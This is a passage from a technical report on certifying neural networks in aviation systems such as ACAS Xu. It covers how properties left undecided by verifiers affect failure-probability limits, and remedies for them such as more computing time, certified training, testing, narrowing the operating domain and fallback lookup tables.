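| Every proof holds for the deployed network | The condition fails throughout one "proved" cell of average weight | Adds about 10⁻⁴ to λ |
| The cells cover every input that occurs | One demand in 100,000 falls outside them | Adds up to 10⁻⁵ to λ |
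| The weight of the undecided cells is known | It is 2%, not 0.2% | Limit rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The draws follow the profile within those cells | A violating corner receives 1% of the demands there but only 0.01% of the draws | λ is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the draws miss the corner 74% of the time |
| The draws are independent | They come from 30 encounters, each with 100 almost identical inputs | Limit rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
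| The network and its use stay the same | Engineers retrain the network | Limit no longer applies |

A single wrong proof could contribute fifty times as much as the calculated limit. Engineers can check the proofs with a second verifier and can also run the deployed software on inputs drawn from the proved cells. One violation would show that a proof is wrong or does not apply to the deployed network.

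An applicant also has to add to the undecided share the probability of any inputs the analysis leaves out. Li and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, which have no upper or lower limit, so they replace the full input space with a bounded region that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the excluded probability could be as large as 10⁻⁵, five times the limit in the worked case.

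The weight of the undecided cells is also an estimate. Suppose engineers have records of 10,000 independent encounters, and 20 of them fall in the undecided cells. The best estimate of the weight is 0.2%, but the 95% upper limit is 0.29%, which raises the limit on λ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The calculation now combines two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so the result is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence.

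Records of real encounters may not exist for a new system. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) rank the sources for the expected distribution of each ODD parameter, from most to least preferred: real-world data, simulations, a physically justified assumption, and expert judgement or existing standards. They compare the verification data with this distribution using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treat a value below 0.05 as strong evidence that the data are representative.

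That test is too coarse to confirm the weight of a rare group of cells. Suppose 0.2% of demands fall in the undecided cells, but only 0.02% of the data do. If the comparison uses just two groups, decided and undecided, the divergence is about 0.003, so the data would pass easily even though they understate the weight of the undecided cells by a factor of ten.

Stefani and colleagues also check each parameter separately and leave the joint distribution out of scope. In a data set where half the intruders are close, half are fast and the two are unrelated, a quarter of the encounters involve a close, fast intruder. If the close intruders in service are always the fast ones, the true share is half, even though each parameter still matches its expected distribution. The weights in the worked case depend on combinations of parameters, so engineers have to check those combinations directly.

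Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are evenly distributed within each cell and note that a safety case would need to justify this. The assumption is more plausible for very small cells. Drawing inputs from recorded encounters avoids the assumption, but cells that aircraft seldom enter may contain too few encounters.

Whether demands can be treated as independent depends on what counts as a demand. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017), a paper on nuclear protection systems, defines a demand as the whole sequence from the start of unsafe operation to shutdown, not one cycle of the control loop. Months may pass between such events, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. A collision avoidance network, however, produces many outputs during one encounter, and consecutive inputs are very similar. If the 2 × 10⁻⁶ applies to a single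 output and an encounter involves 40 of them, the probability of at least one violation in the encounter is at most 8 × 10⁻⁵, even if violations tend to occur together.

Purely statistical tools rely on other assumptions instead of the proofs. RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy and Perl recommend, run the network on randomly changed inputs and record the highest score it gives to a wrong answer each time. They fit a normal distribution to these scores, transforming the data first if necessary, and use it to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. The 3,000 draws in the worked case require no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's results were within 1% of the exact rates on small networks and took less than 16 minutes. If that means one percentage point, the error could be five times the 0.002 that the proofs establish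 without any testing.

### Possible perfection

Another way to turn proofs into a probability is to estimate how likely the software is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. This differs from correctness, which engineers judge against written requirements that may be wrong. Perfect software never fails, so the probability of a failure on a demand cannot exceed the probability that the software is imperfect, as Rushby shows. A complete proof can give an assessor grounds for a low probability of imperfection.

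A partly decided set gives much weaker grounds. Suppose an assessor believes that each of the 500 undecided properties in the worked case has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are true is then 0.7%. Even if each has only a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is almost 5%. That is 24 times the worst-case limit of 0.002 from the operating profile, so the argument from perfection adds nothing here. Undecided properties in neighbouring cells are probably correlated, which would make the estimate less pessimistic, but the assessor would also have to justify a figure for the correlation.

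Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence that software is perfect, because software with a tiny failure probability would also pass. They therefore propose "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. In their example, a reactor protection system faces about two demands a year for 50 years, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand gives it a 99% chance of meeting all 100 demands.

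By the same measure, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ from the worked case would be enough for about 5,000 demands. Rushby's fleet flies 10⁷ hours, so with one encounter every 100 hours it would face 100,000 demands. The chance of no violation across all of them could be as low as 82%.

Perfection is more useful for a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of system failure is at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand and pB is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

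A network with undecided properties could serve as the complex channel in a two-channel system. Rushby considers a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴ feasible for a simple, formally verified channel, with about a tenth of that allowed for errors in the verification tool. Multiplying this by the network's worst-case limit of 0.002 gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ per demand before any testing. This holds only if the simple channel can prevent the same violations without relying on the network.

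### Undecided properties are not a random sample

Undecided cells tend to lie near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. When the method of Li and colleagues stops, its undecided regions cover that entire boundary. We therefore cannot assume that violations are as rare in the undecided cells as elsewhere.

In the longer-trained version of Airbus's stress predictor, about 45% of all test points violated the stability property. The rate was 95% among points that CROWN left undecided, and zero among those still undecided after a search for violations. The violation rate among undecided properties therefore depends heavily on which methods the engineers have already used.

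This is a strong objection to leaving undecided properties out of the denominator, or to assuming they are violated at the same rate as the decided ones. It does not affect the range from P to P + U or the worst-case limit of 0.002, since both allow for every undecided property to be false. It also does not affect the 3,000 draws, because they come from the undecided cells. As long as the draws follow the operating profile, it does not matter where in those cells the violations are.

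Clustering matters more when engineers consider the consequences of a violation. Suppose all 500 undecided cells involve close head-on encounters, which account for 0.4% of demands. The undecided cells then make up half of the scenario the system exists to handle. An authority could reasonably reject an argument that treats them as 0.2% of all demands. The applicant should therefore calculate the undecided share for each hazardous scenario as well as for the whole ODD.

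### Test points and the whole domain

The two CIFAR-10 ranges describe 10,000 test images and their immediate surroundings. If the images are a random sample from the operating profile, the results support a claim about how often a new image will have a robust neighbourhood. They do not show that the network behaves acceptably across the whole domain. For a network with five inputs, 10,000 boxes that each span a twentieth of every input's range would cover at most about 0.3% of the volume, even if none overlapped. To support a claim about the whole domain, an applicant needs cells that cover it, as in the worked case.

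A claim weighted by operating probability may still conflict with the authority's expectations about coverage. EASA's guidance calls for complete coverage of the ODD, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Stefani and colleagues divide the ODD into bins and require at least one test scenario in every relevant bin, however unlikely it is. Engineers may remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, such as a large difference in altitude when the aircraft are seconds from their closest approach. In a case study on vertical collision avoidance, this reduced the space to be tested by about 60%. Engineers need the authority's acceptance to remove a bin only because it is improbable.

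The 500 undecided cells would therefore still need tests, even though they carry only 0.2% of demands. The 3,000 draws may miss some of them. A cell that receives one in 10,000 of the demands in the undecided group has a 74% chance of getting no draw. Engineers can add a test for each missed cell, but they cannot count these tests among the 3,000 because they were not drawn according to the profile. Full coverage is also a modest standard because, as Stefani and colleagues stress, a scenario in every bin does not guarantee correct behaviour throughout the bin.

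### Changing properties after seeing the verdicts

Suppose a verifier cannot decide the head-on property for distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, but proves it after an engineer raises the lower limit to 1,550. The summary now reads "100% proved", although the network's behaviour between 1,500 and 1,550 feet is as uncertain as before. Reducing the permitted change to an image from 2/255 to 1/255 has the same effect. In both cases the new proof is valid but supports a narrower claim.

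An applicant can legitimately divide an undecided region into smaller parts, provided the parts still cover all of it. If the verifier proves the part from 1,550 to 1,800 feet and leaves the rest undecided, the applicant can claim credit for that specific part and count the other 50 feet as undecided, weighted by how often intruders appear there. The applicant can show that it hasn't dropped any undecided part by fixing the list of properties and the operating profile before the first run and keeping the original regions in the denominator when calculating the undecided share.

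Engineers can also invalidate the statistical limit by choosing among networks after testing them. Suppose they train 20 networks, each with a violation probability of 0.000998 in its undecided cells. Each network has a 5% chance of producing no violations in 3,000 draws, so the chance that at least one produces none is 64%. If the engineers submit that network and report only its own test, the 95% confidence no longer applies. They can avoid this by choosing the network first and then testing it on new draws.

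## What can be done about the properties left undecided

An applicant can respond to an undecided property by spending more computing time on it, changing the network, testing the undecided input region, changing the requirement, or using something other than the network in that region. Some of these responses can prove the original property, while others prove a weaker one or leave the original undecided but limit the harm.

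The reason code narrows the choice of remedies. If the tool stopped at an unsupported operator, engineers may be able to rewrite that layer in a form the tool accepts. If it returned "unknown" or reached a limit, the remedies below apply.

### More computing time and finer splitting

More computing is the natural first step, because a proof obtained this way fully supports the original claim without any change to the network or the requirement. But the computing time rises steeply. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and checked three network designs on them. A fast bounding tool took 14 to 16 minutes per design. Two exact solvers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes the fast tool had left "unknown".

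The researchers limited the number of boxes by fixing both aircraft's speeds. With all five inputs free, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and the exact solvers would need eight to ten months at the same pace. Current tools are much faster, but the hardest cases still take most of the time. For example, doubling the time limit for the image properties that timed out in the tests for VNN-COMP 2026 could add another 35 days of computing.

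Changing a verifier's settings may help more than raising its time limit. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran α,β-CROWN on the same small networks with two ways of splitting, allowing 100 seconds per property. On networks with one convolutional layer, it proved 45% of the ordinary properties when splitting on neurons and 35% when splitting on inputs. Engineers can therefore try other settings and a second sound verifier on the undecided parts before they raise the limit.

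Finer splitting works best for networks with few inputs. Collins Aerospace uses it to prove an upper limit on a network's generalisation error, which is its error on inputs outside the training data. Engineers usually estimate this error statistically, with a confidence level. Clavière's method instead proves a limit for each region of the input space. Where a proof fails, the method adds new data and divides the region more finely, using rules of thumb to keep the amount of new data as small as possible.

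New data can matter as much as smaller regions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network imitates a function that rises steadily from 10 at one end of a region to 12 at the other, and the error threshold is 2. The engineers first try to verify the whole region. They then calculate the correct value at the midpoint, which is 11, and try to verify each half.

| Region | Correct value | Verifier's limits on the output | Largest possible error |
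|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 10 to 12 | 9.5 to 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Left half | 10 to 11 | 9.6 to 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Right half | 11 to 12 | 10.8 to 12.4 | 1.4 |

Both halves now meet the threshold. Without the new data point, the correct value in each half could still be anywhere from 10 to 12, and the largest possible error would be 2.4. The proof also depends on knowing that the function rises steadily. If it had a sharp peak between two data points, the network could miss the peak and still pass.

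The method supports a limit on the error over the whole input space with no confidence level attached, but it suits only networks with few inputs because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* also includes a workflow that checks the ACAS Xu networks with an adaptive mesh, whose regions vary in size.

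### Changing the network

If a property stays undecided because the bounds are loose, engineers can train a network that gives tighter bounds. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in that number. The six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues report on come from a method called MTL-IBP, which uses a weighted sum:

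loss = (1 − a) × loss on attacked inputs + a × loss at the worst-case bounds.

The first term measures errors on inputs that a search has found, and the second measures the worst outputs that interval propagation cannot rule out. A larger value of *a*, between 0 and 1, puts more weight on making the network easy to verify.

The two-unit network shows how this can work. If its output is y = v(h₁ − h₂), where v is a weight that training can change, interval propagation gives an upper bound of v for x in [−1, 1]. The property "y is at most 0.25" is undecided at v = 1, but once training has reduced v to 0.25, a single pass proves it. Reducing v does not change this network's output, which is always 0. In a real network, such weights usually help distinguish between inputs, and shrinking them reduces accuracy.

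Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The networks with certified training labelled only 57% to 85% correctly, and some of their properties still timed out. An applicant has to set a minimum accuracy before training, because a useless network that gives every image the same label is still perfectly robust.

Using a very small network avoids the problem more reliably. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied a fault detector for reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Its two networks each have one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons, so the verifier has to check at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons for each, and it always reached a decisive verdict. The detector also caught 99.6% of the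 anomalies in the validation data.

The networks can be this small because conventional code first estimates friction from the measurements and summarises the changes in histograms, which the networks then classify. The proofs cover only the networks. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the whole algorithm from measurement to verdict, because its designers had not built it for formal verification. An applicant who copies this design still needs other evidence for the code that runs before the networks.

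Engineers can also keep the network and round its inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes a rounding step that leaves finitely many possible input values. A program can then run the network on all of them, so no property remains undecided. The paper reports acceptable accuracy for ACAS Xu. The approach works only for networks with a handful of input variables, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The rounding also becomes part of the design, so the applicant has to show that treating nearby situations as identical is safe.

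Engineers who retrain or alter the network also have to rerun the verifier on every property, because the earlier verdicts applied to the old network. Some properties that the verifier had proved may now be undecided.

### Testing the open region

When engineers still cannot prove a property, they can test the region left undecided. They often start with a gradient attack, as Airbus did, and restart it from another random input if it finds no violation.

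Zhou and colleagues built networks on which this search fails. For each region, they chose an input near the edge and trained the network to give it the wrong label. At the same time, they ran an attack on the region and trained the network to correctly label the inputs the attack found. They kept only the violations that were missed by 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and by a second collection of attacks. This left 206 hidden violations in 26 small networks, some with only 10 input dimensions.

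The violations are hard to find because correctly labelled inputs lie very close to them. One of the networks takes 25 input values, each of which may change by up to 0.5. On average, its hidden violations were 0.00026 away from an input with the correct label. If the violating inputs filled a cube extending that far in each direction, a random sample from the region would hit it with a probability of about 10⁻⁸².

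Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers, in seven configurations, on these regions for up to 100 seconds each. In three of the nine kinds of network, no configuration found any of the 72 hidden violations. Most runs ended undecided, although every region contained a violation. But at Airbus, all 23 properties still undecided after a failed search turned out to be true. A property that remains undecided after a failed search can therefore be either true or false.

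Ordinary training is unlikely to hide violations as well as deliberate planting does, but the planted violations were hidden with adversarial training, which many developers use to make networks more robust. If an applicant trains and tests a network with the same attack, the network may have learned to pass that particular test. Searching in several different ways helps. On Zhou and colleagues' networks with sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN found 65% of the hidden violations on average when it split on inputs, but none when it split on neurons.

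Networks with known violations can also expose faulty verifiers. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for regions with known violations because they shared a library that handled one type of layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they compute bounds with the same code. VNN-COMP 2025 included a set of problems in which every property was false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that any proof reported for these problems probably indicates a bug.

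If a deliberate search finds no violations, the property remains undecided. The result also cannot support a statistical limit on how often violations occur, because the search does not draw its inputs from the operating profile.

### Narrowing the ODD or weakening the requirement

An applicant can also exclude the undecided part from the ODD, or relax the condition until the verifier can prove it, and then claim only what the new proof covers.

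An applicant who narrows the input region of an undecided property has to justify the change by how the aircraft will operate, because a verifier's failure to reach a verdict does not make a situation less likely or less dangerous. Suppose a property is undecided only for intruder speeds above 1,100 feet per second. If no aircraft in the intended airspace can fly that fast, the original region was larger than necessary and the applicant can reduce it. If some can, removing those speeds means that the system no longer protects against aircraft flying that fast. The applicant then needs an operating limitation or another system to cover those encounters, and has to revise the safety assessment.

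Sometimes an industry standard sets the minimum domain. HCAS, a simplified open-source version of ACAS Xu's horizontal logic, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and covers distances up to 56,000 feet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that the standard for the real system covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots and requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet. The smaller domain is reasonable for research, but an applicant who adopted it to avoid undecided properties could not claim to meet the standard.

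One simple way to weaken a requirement is to prove robustness against smaller disturbances. Longuet and colleagues asked domain experts which disturbances mattered for the satellite's measurements. They settled on random noise, a slow drift, missing data and a change of scale, and the study used the verifier to find how large a disturbance the networks could tolerate. That limit is useful only when compared with the disturbances in the real sensors. Suppose the proof holds for noise of up to 1%. If the sensor's noise never exceeds 0.5%, the applicant can lower an original requirement of 2% without losing anything in service, but if the noise reaches 1.5%, part of the real operating range has no proof.

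The change record should contain the old and new wording, the operational reason, the affected parts of the safety assessment, and the name of the person who approved the change. It should also state that the change followed an undecided verdict, because otherwise a reviewer would have no reason to ask what happened to the rest of the region.

### A fallback for the regions without a proof

The remaining option is to not use the network in regions where it is unproved. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, discusses a general design of this kind, in which a monitor switches from a neural network to a simpler and safer backup.

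ACAS Xu suits this approach because a trusted backup already exists, namely the lookup table that the networks imitate. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the specification and build a hybrid system in five steps:

1. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. A verifier tries to prove that the network gives only those advisories anywhere in the box.
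4. They store the table entries for every box without a proof. This collection is called the safety net.
5. In flight, a check module finds the current box. If it is in the safety net, the table supplies the advisory. Otherwise the network does.

If the table gives "weak left" at every corner of a box, the network must advise "weak left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" instead, either advisory is acceptable. The table gives a single advisory for 87% of the boxes.

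This design treats undecided boxes the same as violated ones, so an imprecise verifier increases memory use but does not make the system less safe. Engineers could even skip the 48 to 63 hours of exact solving and use the table for every box that the fast tool left undecided. The same reasoning could apply to Airbus's stress predictor, which replaces a slow physical simulation. Maintenance planners do not need an answer within a second, so they could run the simulation for inputs in an undecided region.

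For the original ACAS Xu networks, Damour and colleagues calculate that a safety net storing the boxes without a proof would take up 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes each, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. Their retrained networks need a much smaller safety net, but published figures differ. Their 2021 paper gives about 4 kilobytes for each of two designs, which is less than 0.1% of the boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* attributes 162 and 39 kilobytes to the same work, which would be 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes if each box also takes 24 bytes. In both accounts, the networks take up far more memory than the safety net.

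The 2026 study runs each network on every point of the table, without using a verifier, and stores the points where the network and the table disagree. The table below gives its results for HCAS and for VCAS, a similar system that advises climbs and descents.

| System | Grid points handed to the fallback | Networks | Fallback table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 0.35% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
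| VCAS | 2.23% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB of memory. A more compact file format could reduce the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB. The fallback also adds little delay, since each advisory took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer and the system needs only one per second.

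The study argues that this construction meets several objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning, because the combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. For inputs between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing over a full circle, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead. MathWorks warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions, so an applicant still has to justify the rounding. The box method of Damour and colleagues avoids this gap because its proofs cover every input in a box.

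A fallback can also be needed more often in dangerous encounters than its overall share indicates. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of the points where the right advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those that require a turn. A fallback for these networks would have to handle 30% to 43% of the turning cases, which are the cases the system is meant for. An applicant should therefore report the fallback's share separately for these encounters.

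Boniol and colleagues conclude that storing parts of the table partly defeats the purpose of compressing it into networks, and propose replacing the networks. They store the advisories in a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input that keeps only one copy of each repeated branch. One table with almost 90 million entries becomes a diagram of 483,638 nodes with exactly the same advisories. Checking a property on the diagram always gives an answer. An applicant whose network only imitates a finite table should consider whether the network is necessary.

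Fallback tables become impractical as the input space grows. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If a network still disagreed with the table at 0.35% of the grid points, its fallback would need about 4.2 million entries, compared with about 190 for HCAS.

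No such table is possible for images, because there are far too many possible pictures. Using a monitor to restrict the network to regions with a proof would not work either. Those regions contain only images that differ from a test image by a few brightness steps per pixel, so a new camera image would almost never fall inside one, and the monitor would call the fallback nearly all the time.

Designers of camera-based systems have to use other kinds of monitors. For example, He and Schumann combine statistical analysis with run-time monitoring for a network that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway's centreline. This can reduce risk, but it does not restrict the network to inputs for which a verifier has proved its behaviour.

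### A disposition record for one property

A reviewer needs to see what happened to each undecided property, whichever remedy the applicant chooses. The illustrative record below uses invented results, and no standard prescribes its form. It continues the example of the head-on property, which the verifier has proved only from 1,550 feet upwards.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Open part | Distances from 1,500 to 1,550 feet, with the property's full range for all other inputs |
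| Verdict and reason code | Undecided, step limit |
| Limits used | 10,000 subproblems, then 100,000 with a time limit of five hours |
| Other attempts | A second verifier with separate bounding code was also undecided. A search with 1,000 restarts found no violation |
| Remedy | The lookup table supplies the advisory throughout the open part, including at exactly 1,550 feet |
| Evidence for the remedy | No table entry used there advises "clear of conflict". Tests confirm that the system switches correctly on both sides of 1,550 feet |
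| Resulting claim | The system as a whole meets the requirement from 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Remaining doubt | The table's advisory may be unsuitable between grid points. The proof above 1,550 feet assumes exact arithmetic, and a separate analysis covers rounding |
| Acceptance | The verification lead proposes the remedy, an independent safety engineer reviews it, and the authority accepts it as part of the certification evidence |
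| Reopen if | The network, the table or the switching logic changes |

The verdict stays "undecided" even after the authority accepts the remedy, because the fallback table changes the system without proving anything new about the network. If another project reused the network without the table, its engineers would have to address the undecided part again.
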